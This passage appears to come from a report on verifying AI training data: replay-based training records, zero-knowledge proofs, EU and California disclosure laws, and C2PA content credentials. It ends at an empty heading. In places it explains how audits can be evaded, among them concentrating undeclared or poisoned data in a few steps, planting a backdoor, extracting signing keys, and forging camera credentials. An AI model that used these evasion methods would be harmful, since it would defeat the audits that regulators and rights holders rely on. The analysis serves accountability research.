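They tested the system on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. In the reference run, with 2.02 billion weights on two GPUs, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. A 100-hour run would therefore take up to 119 hours, a delay that a developer in a copyright dispute might well accept. But the largest model was tiny by commercial standards, and the chips in this setting spend much of their time waiting for each other, so some of the extra work doesn't show up in the training time.

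What outsiders can check depends on what the developer publishes:

- **Open training.** The developer publishes the data and the weights. Anyone can confirm that the published data went into the model, and that particular test questions did not.
- **Open weights.** The developer publishes the weights and keeps the data private. Outsiders can still check that particular material, such as a set of test questions, is absent from the record.
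- **Online access only.** Outsiders can certify nothing, presumably because they have no weights to compare with the record.

Most of the best-known commercial models fall into the last group. Their developers would have to give an auditor the weights before such a record could help.

The record also starts with whatever weights the developer supplies. The verifier receives a copy, and random starting weights hold no trace of earlier training data. But Liu and Sharma make no claim about starting weights that come from an earlier model. If Cursor had recorded the training of Composer 2 this way, the record would have covered Cursor's own data but none of the text Moonshot used to train Kimi. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes a deliberate version of this problem, in which a developer trains first on its private collection and then on the approved data.

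### How many bad steps escape

Suppose the software replays a share *p* of the steps, and that replaying a bad step always exposes it. Each bad step then escapes with probability 1 − *p*. If there are *k* of them, all escape with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so

probability of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

| Steps with undeclared data (*k*) | 1% of steps replayed | 5% replayed | 10% replayed |
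|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 40% | 65% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |
| 300 | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If a developer swapped the data in just 300 steps of a 100,000-step training run, software that repeated only one step in a hundred would probably detect the swap. Computing records can't reveal one.

But the odds depend on how many steps contain undeclared data, and one step can hold a lot of text. Suppose each batch contains 4 million tokens, enough for about 30 novels. A developer that put 30 undeclared novels into one batch would have a 1 per cent chance of detection, rising to 26 per cent if it spread them over 30 steps. Liu and Sharma report near-certain detection of any amount of tampering that earlier research had found effective for poisoning, but they spread the tampering evenly over the run, whereas a careful cheat would concentrate it in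 a few steps. The 250 poisoned documents from the earlier experiment would fit easily into one such batch, though a backdoor planted in a single step might not last.

The formula assumes that a replay always exposes a bad step. This is reasonable for swapped data, because the replay compares the whole optimizer state, which a different batch would change. The proven guarantee is much weaker if someone edits the weights directly, leaves the optimizer state alone, and hides the edit from the fingerprint. Only the one randomly chosen weight could then reveal the change, so an edit to 2,000 of 2 billion weights would have a one in a million chance of being caught in each replayed step. However, when Liu and Sharma searched for hidden edits of this kind on a model with 100 million weights, they found none that changed the model's behaviour much without damaging its ordinary performance.

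A larger worry is that the replay runs on the developer's machines. The verifier only checks the signed results, which shifts the computation from the auditor to the developer but also gives the developer physical control of the program that signs the evidence. Liu and Sharma scramble the program to protect its keys, and they assume that the developer can't forge its behaviour, extract its code or modify it undetected. They describe some of their other protections as best-effort. A developer that extracted the keys could sign a flawless record of a run that never happened. Copy protection for films and games relies on similar scrambling, and determined users have often broken it.

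Running the signing program inside trusted hardware would make this harder, though buyers would again have to trust the chip maker. Liu and Sharma's formal argument also allows the program to supply a mathematical proof that it ran correctly, but they chose scrambling for the practical version because it is faster.

### Proving the arithmetic

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For training, the statement would be that a given procedure, applied to the dataset with a given digest, produced the weights with a given digest. Such a proof would suit a developer with trade secrets, because it would replace the independent auditor whom UNTP proposes for factories. However, *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that the training procedure, often a trade secret too, is written into the proof or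 the program that checks it, so it would not stay secret.

To build the proof, the developer first commits to the data and weights by publishing short fingerprints of them, which it can't later match to different data or weights. It then rewrites the training as a very large set of equations. Much of the work is showing that long sums have the totals the developer claims. A method called sumcheck handles a sum of about a billion terms in 30 rounds. In each round the verifier sends a random number, and the developer's reply halves the number of terms left to check. Because the numbers are random, a developer that started from a false total would have a negligible chance of passing.

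Checking a proof usually takes a few seconds at most, but producing it is very slow. Xia and colleagues give several reasons, including that training uses numbers 8 or 16 bits long while some proof systems use numbers of about 256 bits, and that the proof must account for every intermediate value in the calculation. Proving one fine-tuning step on a model with 7 billion weights used about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, and the work fitted on one chip only because the software handled the layers one at a time.

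*zkDL* (2023) presented the first zero-knowledge proof of deep-learning training. Liu and Sharma report that it takes under a second per update for a network with 10 million weights. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *zkLLMPoT* that a later system, Kaizen, needed 882 seconds per step for an image classifier of that size. Xia and colleagues warn that such figures come from different hardware and security settings, so the gap may be weak evidence of which method is better. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* that proving a full training run of the same type of classifier step by step would take 118,671 hours, or more than 13 years.

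Proofs of training for language models have so far mostly covered adapters, small sets of extra weights trained while the original model stays fixed. VeriLoRA, one such system, takes 122 to 249 seconds to prove one training step for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At 249 seconds per step, proving 10,000 steps would take 29 days on one GPU, while the training would take about 40 minutes.

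At the same ratio, proving the 42,000-chip-hour pretraining run from the earlier example would take a thousand chips nearly five years. The real figure would probably be higher, since pretraining changes every weight. Liu and Sharma mention a 2026 proposal by Peigné, Nguyen and Wang to certify frontier training with dedicated hardware, and describe the proposal as a formal sketch.

### Proofs that include the licence

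*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) ties a proof of adapter training to rules about data. Before training, the developer hashes each example together with its source, its licence and the way it was processed. The developer then hashes those digests in pairs and repeats this on the results until one digest remains. Publishing that digest commits the developer to the whole dataset. To show later that an example belongs to a set of 200,000, the developer needs only 18 other digests.

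The developer also publishes its rules, such as which licences it will accept and how many medical texts it may use in each pass through the data. For every training step, it proves that the batch came from the committed dataset and obeyed the rules, and that the arithmetic was correct. The software combines these proofs into a single file of 4 to 6 megabytes, which anyone can check in under 200 milliseconds.

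Each step took 16.8 to 31.2 seconds to prove, so 10,000 steps would take about two to four days. The proof requires rounded arithmetic, which made the model slightly worse at predicting text (perplexity, a measure of error, rose by 2 to 3 per cent). Akgül and colleagues conclude that the method is feasible today, which seems fair for adapters. But Xia and colleagues couldn't find the model's size in the paper, and without it nobody can tell how proving times would grow with model size.

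The proof starts from a public model, so it doesn't cover the data used to train that model. It also relies on licence labels that the developer attached. If the developer copied them from Hugging Face, where many are wrong, it could produce a valid proof that it had used only commercially licensed data when it had not.

Liang and colleagues made proofs require much less computation by proving only the finished model's loss, not how it was trained. The developer commits to the finished weights, the auditor then chooses some texts, and the developer proves the model's loss on them. By adding up measurements of the main operations, the team estimates that the proof takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for 13 billion. They caution that the result does not guarantee provenance. It could still help with membership inference, because a developer could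 prove its model's loss on a disputed newspaper article without publishing the weights. The newspaper would know that the figure was genuine, but would still need a reference model for comparison.

### When the developer knows the questions

A sound proof can still support a misleading certificate. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) examines schemes that certify a property of a private model, such as accuracy or fairness, by testing it on audit data. If the developer knows that data in advance, it can train a model that does well in the audit and badly elsewhere. In one experiment, a model passed a test requiring 99 per cent accuracy and then scored about 30 per cent on fresh examples of the same kind. The mathematics was correct, and the developer had trained the model honestly on the data it chose.

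Of nine published schemes, Luck and colleagues judged six to be at least partly vulnerable. Three had no protection. The other three were described too loosely for a firm verdict, but their papers suggested using public test data, which would make them vulnerable. The remedy is to make the developer commit to its model first and then test it on fresh data that is independent of the model and its training. If an auditor reuses the test data, the next developer, or the same one a year later, can tailor its model to it.

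Liang and colleagues follow this order by having the auditor choose the texts only after the commitment. The same precaution would also help in searches for forbidden works. If an auditor looked for the same thousand books every year, a developer could remove those thousand and keep the rest of a pirated library. Schemes for recycled plastic make a similar mistake when they announce every audit visit in advance.

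### Where the data came from

All these methods identify the bytes that went into a model, but they don't show whether a text's owner agreed to its use or whether its label is true. Tan, Gascón and colleagues assume that someone has already authenticated the dataset and exclude forged datasets from the attacks they consider, which they say matches earlier research on proofs of training. Cryptographers can't inspect contracts, so it is sensible for them to leave authentication to others. But this leaves much unanswered for a buyer who wants to know whether the data was lawful.

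Suppose a company sells a developer an archive of 20,000 novels with forged licensing contracts. The developer hashes the files, lists them in a signed record and trains on nothing else. The hashes match, replays of the training run succeed, and a zero-knowledge proof confirms that each novel is recorded as having an approved licence. The German biofuel database had the same problem when it held valid certificates from a producer in the Emirates that may not have existed. Its records were consistent because they all relied on the producer's own claim.

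Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) explain in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that a program running on trusted hardware can prove which website it fetched a file from, but not that the website's content is correct. A developer could use this to show that it took an article from the newspaper's own server and not from a pirate library. But the proof would be just as valid for a copy fetched from a blog that had reposted the article under an open licence without the newspaper's permission.

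## Training-data disclosure laws in practice

Developers can choose whether to sign or prove a record of a training run, but the European Union has required a public summary of the training data since August 2025, and California has since January 2026. Both laws also cover developers that would never apply for a voluntary certificate such as Fairly Trained's. Neither law provides for routine audits of the data, so for now buyers largely have to trust the summaries.

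### What California requires

California's law, known as AB 2013, is now California Civil Code section 3111. It covers generative AI that the developer released in 2022 or later and that Californians can use, whether free or paid. Before offering such a system, or a substantial modification of one, the developer must post documentation of the training data on its website. Goodwin's *California’s AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), an alert from a law firm, lists twelve items that the documentation must cover:

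- **Origin.** The sources or owners of the datasets, whether the developer bought or licensed them, when it collected the data, and whether it used synthetic data, meaning data that an AI system generated.
- **Contents.** The number and types of data points, and whether they include copyrighted or otherwise protected material, personal information, or aggregate information about groups of consumers.
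- **Use.** How the datasets serve the system's purpose, how the developer cleaned them, and when it first used them.

The developer must provide only a "high-level summary" of all this, which the law does not define. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces how the wording became weaker. An early version of the bill required "a description" of the data. After industry groups objected that the bill was technically impractical and would expose trade secrets, legislators settled for a summary, allowed general ranges for the number of data points, and limited the law to generative AI.

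No agency is assigned to enforce AB 2013. Shen and colleagues expect the state's attorney general to use California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows penalties of up to 2,500 dollars per violation. An author who sued privately would have to show a financial loss from the missing disclosure, not from the use of her book, and could win only an injunction or restitution.

Accounts differ on who must publish the disclosure when one company builds on another's model. According to Shen and colleagues, late amendments left the duty with the original developer. The law also covers companies that fine-tune, according to Goodwin and to *Exploring California’s Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act* (Sharron, Waldmann Agarwal and Fattal, 2026). Even if they are right, the relevant section of the law concerns data "used by the developer", so Cursor's statement on Composer 2 could arguably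 leave out Moonshot's data.

### The European form

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to give a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content. Unlike California, the EU has a standard form for this, the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the form as six pages long, with three sections. The provider identifies itself and the model in the first, lists its data sources in the second (public datasets, private datasets, crawled websites, user data, synthetic data and anything else), and explains in the third how it respected opt-outs and removed illegal content.

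The form requires the most detail about crawled websites. Large developers must name the top 10 per cent of the domains they crawled, ranked by how much they took from each. Small firms need to name only the top 5 per cent or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower, according to Pinsent Masons, a law firm. Pinsent Masons also points out a gap for private datasets. A developer that obtained one from a third party, without a commercial licence from the rights holders, has to name it only if its use is already public. A dataset bought from a data broker can therefore go unnamed.

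The EU's disclosure duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission's AI Office could not enforce it until a year later. Developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, by the digital-policy group Open Future, warns that developers might present new models as updates of old ones to gain time.

The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The requests went to more than thirty providers, and some concerned copyright and missing summaries, according to *Bruselas manda sus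 primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026), a Spanish technology blog post and a weak source.

The AI Office can check whether a provider has filled in the form correctly, but it will not check whether the provider used a particular work. The Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* explains that authors must prove in national courts that their work was used. To do so, they must rely on membership inference, which rarely works for a single text.

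### OpenAI and Anthropic compared

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* fits on one page. Anthropic's is longer and takes the twelve items one by one. The table draws on OpenAI's text and, for Anthropic, on the passages that Goodwin describes and that Johnston quotes in *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?*

| Item | OpenAI | Anthropic |
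|---|---|---|
| Sources | Public data, data from partners, and material from users, trainers and researchers | Public web pages from its own crawler, data bought from third parties, labelling services, users who opted in, and internally generated data |
| Amount | "Trillions of tokens" | "Billions of tokens" |
| Copyright | Some data "may be protected by copyright", and some is in the public domain | Data "may include" material that others hold rights in, as is standard in the industry, and some is in the public domain |
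| Personal data | May be present; OpenAI takes steps to reduce it, and users can opt out | Present "incidentally" in web data; Anthropic uses it only to teach the model language, and sometimes obscures sensitive data |
| Synthetic data | Used | Used |
| Dates | Collected since about 2018, first used in 2021 | Collection dates are in each model's own documentation |

Neither company names a single dataset. The law requires them to state whether their training data contains copyrighted material, and both answer that it "may". A text is protected by copyright as soon as someone writes it, so any developer that trains on the public web has used protected work and could say so. Google's statement covers everything from its advertising tools to YouTube. Shen and colleagues quote it as saying that Google uses protected material "under applicable licenses or pursuant to law", which includes both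 what it has licensed and what it thinks it may use without a licence.

Anthropic is a little more informative about sources, since it tells site owners that it runs its own crawler. Its *Transparency Hub* also gives slightly more detail on synthetic data than its legal statement does, saying that other models generated some of the data for Claude Sonnet 5.5. It does not name those models, so the data's lineage remains unknown.

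OpenAI disclosed more in its 2020 paper on GPT-3, which gave each source's share of the training text, than in its legal statement, which gives no shares. The statement also dates the first use of its datasets to 2021, a year after that paper appeared, presumably because OpenAI counted only the data behind systems that the law covers.

Johnston compared Anthropic's statement with outside evidence. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024, so if Anthropic uses similar amounts, the statement's "billions" is too low by a factor of thousands. Anthropic refers readers to its model documentation for collection dates, but Johnston could not find them in the documentation for Claude Opus 4.7. The statement also doesn't mention that Anthropic hired someone in 2024 to obtain "all the books in the world" for scanning, or that it downloaded pirated books, which a lawsuit revealed.

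Johnston assumes that these books were used to train models the law covers, which outsiders can't confirm from the statement. Still, as with the recycling frauds, the public learned about the pirated books from outsiders, in this case authors who sued, and not from the statement. Johnston also used an AI detector to argue that a chatbot wrote the whole statement. Whether it did matters less than whether anyone at Anthropic checked the text against the data.

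### Grading the European summaries

Blankvoort and colleagues, from Trinity College Dublin and Mozilla, did the first systematic review of the EU summaries. They wrote 242 questions about what a good summary should contain, scored each answer 1, 0.5 or 0, and gave important questions more weight. They then averaged the scores into two grades, one for transparency (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and one for usefulness (whether readers can find the summary, understand it and act on it).

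A search in January 2026 found four training-data summaries, plus a similar document from Microsoft. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI had published none. The Swiss AI Initiative's summary for its open model Apertus received the highest grades, an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness. Microsoft's document for Phi-4 received a D and an F. In response to the form's question about collecting public data, Microsoft wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

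The number of summaries has since grown quickly. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity counted 39 in the week that enforcement began (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). By December, its online tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80, including several from Chinese companies that had published nothing in August. It also listed 46 models without a summary, among them Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's Sora 2. The figure of 46 is based on the lab's preliminary reading of the law, and some of those models may not need a separate summary.

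The threat of fines probably helped produce more summaries, but their quality is still mediocre. Every graded summary from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and xAI has a C or C+ for transparency and between a C and a D+ for usefulness. In August the lab found that no provider had named the websites it crawled, although the form has a field for them. Most cited Common Crawl without giving the version, so nobody could look up which pages that version included. The AI Office could start by checking for empty fields, which takes no technical skill.

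The grades measure how well a developer filled in the form, not whether its answers are true. Bria AI, which says it trains only on licensed data, scored 100 per cent for transparency in the section on scraped data. Its answer may well be accurate, but a developer that scraped millions of pages and denied it would get the same score in that section, and would score higher than one that admitted scraping but didn't list the sites.

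Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI companies on what they disclose, produced similar findings before either law had much effect. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) reports that training data was among the most opaque subjects in the December 2025 edition, particularly how companies acquire it and its characteristics. In the index's *Anthropic Transparency Report* (Stanford CRFM), reviewers noted that the company described how its crawler behaves but did not say which sources it had used for Claude 4.

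### Why developers write so little

The usual reason for giving little detail is trade secrecy. Goodwin compares a company's choice of data and its cleaning methods to a secret recipe that rivals could copy. It also points out that developers often cannot tell who holds the rights to text they found in public places, and that California has published no guidance on how much detail is enough. Without guidance, smaller developers are likely to imitate the first disclosure statements, which may then set the standard.

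Shen and colleagues note that a frank list of copyrighted sources could also become evidence against a developer in a lawsuit. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims about pirated books, 600,000 times California's maximum penalty for one violation. A court might count many violations, but developers would still have good reason to be vague about their sources.

Orr, the critic who cited the Stanford index, thinks the developer's reasons for choosing the data matter most, and that even a complete list of contents would leave them out. Outsiders don't know how the crawlers of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI find new pages or decide which to collect first. Research on crawlers suggests that such choices can favour older, English-language sites of established institutions. Developers make many of these decisions ad hoc and later describe them as an orderly process.

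This objection is strong if the concern is bias. It matters less to a novelist who wants to know whether a developer used her book, because she needs the list, not the reasons. Reasons are also harder to verify than lists, since a developer can come up with a respectable reason afterwards.

### xAI's lawsuit

xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. It argued that its datasets are trade secrets, "valuable precisely because they are not public", as Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the complaint. On this view, forced publication would destroy xAI's property without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment forbids. xAI also claimed that the law compels it to speak, against the First Amendment, and that its terms are unconstitutionally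 vague.

Jacqui Irwin, the state legislator who wrote the law, had said that consumers would use the information to "compare competing systems and services", according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*. California's defence builds on this purpose. In its appeal brief, summarised in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026), the state calls the disclosures "classic commercial speech". American courts let governments regulate commercial speech, such as advertising and labels, more freely than other speech. The Knight Institute, which defends free speech, also supports the state. It argues in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) that a few large companies control what the public can learn about these systems, and that transparency laws can reduce that control.

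In March 2026 a federal judge, Jesus Bernal, refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He found only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator* stresses that he did not declare the law constitutional. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and filed its opening brief on 15 May, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*. The appeal was still open at the end of October.

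Much depends on how strictly the appeal judges apply the First Amendment. The lower court used an intermediate test, and xAI wants the strictest one, which few laws survive. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that if xAI wins on that ground, nearly any disclosure law could be at risk, including laws unrelated to AI. A ruling based on trade secrets or vagueness would put fewer other laws at risk.

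Consumers need detail to compare chatbots, but the more detail California demands, the stronger the trade-secret claim against it becomes. Johnston finds xAI's published statement about as vague as OpenAI's. Statements like these help California in court because rivals would learn nothing from them, but consumers would learn nothing from them either.

### Compared with recycled-content rules

No source sets these laws beside the rules for recycled materials, so the comparison here is an inference from how each works.

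| Feature | Recycled materials | AB 2013 | EU summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quantity that must balance | Tonnes bought and sold | No, a general range | No, broad size bands |
| A document that passes to the next buyer | Transaction certificate or supplier's declaration | No | No |
| An inspector with a right of entry | Auditors, and in some countries regulators | No | Partly: the AI Office can demand documents and evaluate models |
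| A penalty for a false claim | Loss of the certificate, sometimes fines | Up to 2,500 dollars per violation | Up to 3 per cent of turnover or 15 million euros |

To make disclosed quantities checkable, regulators would have to require exact token counts for each source instead of ranges, along with the number of times the developer used each source. An auditor could then compare the total with the computing records, though this check would still not detect if the developer had substituted one text for another.

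Several proposals for an AI bill of materials borrow from software, where a bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a program's components. The AI version would list a model's datasets and parent models and travel with the model when someone else builds on it. The EU summaries don't reliably pass on this information. The summary for Hugging Face's SmolLM3 leaves out the details of the earlier model that SmolLM3 came from, and Blankvoort and colleagues recommend adding a link to the parent's summary. A bill of materials also depends on earlier suppliers recording their own components. The Allen Institute could have discovered Llama's part in OLMo 3 from a bill of materials only if the makers of the Big-Math dataset had recorded it in theirs.

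The most serious gap is the lack of an inspector to check developers' disclosures. The EU's power to evaluate a finished model does little to expose a false summary of its training data. Shen and colleagues argue that a claim about copyright can be checked only if outsiders can ask whether a given document is in the training data, and no current law requires developers to allow this. An inspector would also need access to the developer's storage and logs, and the AI Office would have to hire people who could search them.

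American food labels suggest that disclosure rules can be hard to enforce even when a laboratory can measure what is disclosed, as it can with vitamins but not with training data. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration tested random products and found that 48 per cent misstated their vitamin A and C content. Shen and colleagues report that the agency later gave up random testing, and that it won only two court injunctions over misleading labels between 1998 and 2008.

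Japan has taken the lightest approach, issuing a non-binding code in August 2026. The EU's fines are large by comparison but may still be too small for the worst cases. A developer with a turnover of 10 billion euros risks a fine of at most 300 million euros for a false summary, far less than Anthropic agreed to pay over pirated books. A dishonest developer should worry more about a public finding, because authors would then know whom to sue.

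## Content credentials in practice

A content credential is signed metadata, attached to a media file such as a photograph or video, that records the file's origin and edits. A training-data summary, by contrast, is published on the developer's website, separate from the model it describes. The credential format comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), Leica sold the first consumer camera with the feature in October 2023, and Adobe has built it into its Creative Cloud programs.

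### Inside a credential

A credential has three parts (C2PA, 2025). Assertions are statements about the file, such as which device made it or what an editor changed. The claim ties these assertions together, and the signature covers the claim. The assertions must include a list of actions, such as "created" or "edited", and a hash of the file. If someone alters the file, its hash no longer matches the one in the credential.

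Anyone can generate a key and sign a file with it, so C2PA also keeps a trust list of certificate authorities, the companies that issue digital certificates linking a signing key to its holder. According to C2PA, these authorities may issue certificates only to products that its conformance programme has approved. A validator, the program that checks credentials, recomputes the hash, verifies the signature and traces the certificate back to the list. A signature without a certificate from a listed authority can pass the first two checks but fails the third.

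Until recently, C2PA used a provisional trust list, which it froze on 1 January 2026. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists* explains that C2PA's Verify website still used the frozen list after that date, while conforming validators must use the new one. Two validators can therefore give different results for the same signer.

### One photograph, three stops

In an example from C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, a camera takes a picture and records information about itself, a thumbnail of the picture and the hashes. It signs all this and embeds the credential in the JPEG file.

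At the newspaper, an editor crops and brightens the picture, which changes the file so that it no longer matches the camera's hash. An editing program that supports the format checks the camera's credential when it opens the file and records the result. It then writes a second credential that names the original as a "parent ingredient", lists the edits and contains a new hash, and signs it with its own key. A reader can check the new hash against the published picture. Checking the camera's hash requires the original file, and a reader who doesn't have it must trust that the editing program checked the hash correctly.

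The newspaper then posts the picture on a social platform, which shrinks it so that it loads faster, and this breaks the second hash. The platform could sign a third credential that records the resizing, but C2PA acknowledges that platforms that don't support the format routinely remove or damage credentials. C2PA offers two ways to recover them, both of which need a copy of the credentials in an online database. The editing program can add an invisible watermark to the picture that points to the copy, or a validator can search the database for pictures that look similar. The search also finds near matches, so C2PA recommends that a person review the result.

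### The signer and the truth

C2PA says credentials show whether a record is well formed, untampered and signed by someone on the list, not whether it is true. The camera would still sign the picture if the photographer had flooded the street with a fire hose. It would also sign a photograph of a screen showing an AI-generated flood, unless its maker had guarded against this. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* checks that the subject was three-dimensional, but as of December 2026 the service covers only still images.

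The signature also gives less information about people than readers may expect. C2PA (2024) reported in slides that it had removed all reference to human and organisational identity from its core specification to concentrate on how a file came about. A separate body, the Creator Assertions Working Group, took over the work on identity. The credential on the flood picture can therefore show which make of camera took it without naming the photographer.

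*Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) points out that a signature can't reveal events that nobody recorded. An editor who wanted to hide a change could strip the camera's credential, paint out a car, and open the result in a program that starts a new record. The new credential would pass every check. The only clue would be that the recorded history begins in the editing program, which is also true of many legitimate pictures from older cameras.

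### Credentials for datasets and models

C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* extends the format to AI. Datasets are usually text or binary files that can't hold an embedded credential, so the developer stores the credential in a "sidecar" file next to the data. For a large collection, the credential lists the location and hash of each file. The developer can then issue a credential for the model that lists the training data as an ingredient, as the edited photograph's credential lists the original.

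The same method records model lineage. A fine-tuned model has two ingredients, the base model and the fine-tuning dataset. C2PA also suggests a credential for each checkpoint, listing the previous checkpoint and the data used since. If Moonshot and Cursor had both issued these credentials, Composer 2's would have listed Kimi K2.5 as an ingredient, and Kimi K2.5's would have listed the data Moonshot used to train it.

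C2PA's main aim here is to detect tampering. The hashes would expose poisoned documents that an attacker added to a dataset after its owner signed it, but not ones that were already there. Like any signed list, the credential is valid even if the developer has left something out.

The guidance illustrates this with a model that finds brain tumours in scans and a three-part demonstration dataset from the company Metaphysic, with one video in each part. These examples show that the format can hold the information, but not that developers attach credentials to the models they sell. The guidance includes no count of developers who do.

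The format also lets an owner state whether use of a file for AI training by others is "allowed", "constrained" or "not allowed". C2PA took this statement out of its core specification in 2024 and left it to the Creator Assertions Working Group, because it concerns ownership. Nothing technical stops developers from ignoring the statement, and many would never see it, because platforms that strip a file's credential remove the statement too. A signed refusal could still help an owner in court, since a developer whose stored copy of a picture contained one would find it hard to argue that it hadn't known.

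### What platforms do with the labels

In October 2025, Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, tested whether platforms label AI content. Over three weeks it published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of them, or 33 per cent. Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55 per cent. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own AI tools, and TikTok labelled only videos made with its own in-app tool.

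Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* describes a second test in March 2026, which used more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67 per cent, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. Every platform except Instagram had improved, but the size of the improvement is uncertain because the two tests used different files.

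Some of the failures began with the AI tools. Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee, but its AI tool did not seem to attach content credentials and instead marked images with an older, unsigned kind of metadata. *AI disclosure on social media*, from the news industry's standards body IPTC, reports that Instagram recognised some of these images while LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. A certified bale would have the same trouble if each mill accepted only its own scheme's paperwork.

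Indicator recorded whether a label appeared, so a missing label could mean that the platform had deleted the credential or that it had read the credential without displaying it. Andy Parsons of Adobe, a leading figure in C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms read the data for internal purposes without displaying it. Both tests used only AI content, so they don't measure what happens to a genuine photograph with a camera's signature.

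If half the pictures in a feed are AI-generated and the platform never labels a real one by mistake, an unlabelled picture has a 46 per cent chance of being AI-generated at Instagram's labelling rate of 14 per cent, and a 25 per cent chance at Pinterest's rate of 67 per cent. The actual chances are higher, because many AI tools add no marks for a platform to find.

TikTok has since joined C2PA's steering committee, as C2PA (2026) announced in July. Meta's record suggests that a committee seat is weak evidence of what a company's products do.

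### The Nikon certificates

On 27 August 2025 Nikon released software that let its Z6 III camera sign photographs. Eight days later the company confirmed a fault. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) recounts how Adam Horshack, a photographer, first got the camera to validate a picture that an uncertified camera had taken. He then generated an image of a pug flying an aeroplane, converted it into Nikon's own file format, and got the camera to sign it as its own photograph by using the multiple-exposure mode, which combines several shots in one picture.

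Nikon suspended the service and told users that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued. It said their existing credentials were "no longer valid and cannot be used as proof of provenance". This applied to all the genuine photographs taken in those weeks, because their credentials could not be distinguished from those on forgeries made using the same flaw. Cameras could also keep signing after the suspension, since each kept its certificate until its owner next connected it to Nikon's online service.

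Revoking the certificates did not solve the problem either, because most validators did not check for revocation. Horshack found that his images failed when he turned the check on, but it was off by default. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) date the revocation to November 2025 in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*. When they tested the pug image months later, Adobe's inspection tool reported the signature as valid and another tool, Verifieddit, reported it as invalid, but neither mentioned the revocation.

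C2PA made checking whether a certificate has been revoked optional to protect privacy. When a validator checks a certificate online, the company that issued it learns that someone is looking at a file from that signer. Golaszewski and colleagues reply that validators could download a list of all revoked certificates and search it privately, but C2PA's rules forbid this.

Time-stamps complicate the repair. An independent service can certify that a credential existed on a given date, so that validators keep accepting it after the certificate expires or its issuer revokes it. This is sensible when a certificate has only expired. But if Horshack had obtained a time-stamp for the pug image's credential in September, the time-stamp would have predated a revocation in November, and a validator following this rule would accept the credential. Nikon's certificates were unreliable from the day it issued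 them, so a validator would have to reject everything ever signed with them.

Cameras are often offline when they take a picture, so they can't get a time-stamp. Someone has to add one before the certificate expires, or the credential fails. Golaszewski and colleagues show an image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State that passed verification in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. American law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months.

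Golaszewski and colleagues, who include a researcher from the US National Security Agency, also replaced a credential's time-stamp without detection. They changed the location on a photograph from Google's Pixel 10 Pro without invalidating the signature, because the phone left that part of the file out of the hash. They say the conformance programme relies largely on what companies report about their own products, with no examination of the source code. C2PA describes a stricter process, in which a certificate authority analyses evidence about a product's design and security when it issues the certificate. Some of the difference may reflect the age of the version they studied, 0.1. C2PA adopted some of their suggestions in January 2026, but none in the next version in April.

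A year after the fault, Nikon's service was still switched off, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026).

### The legal push

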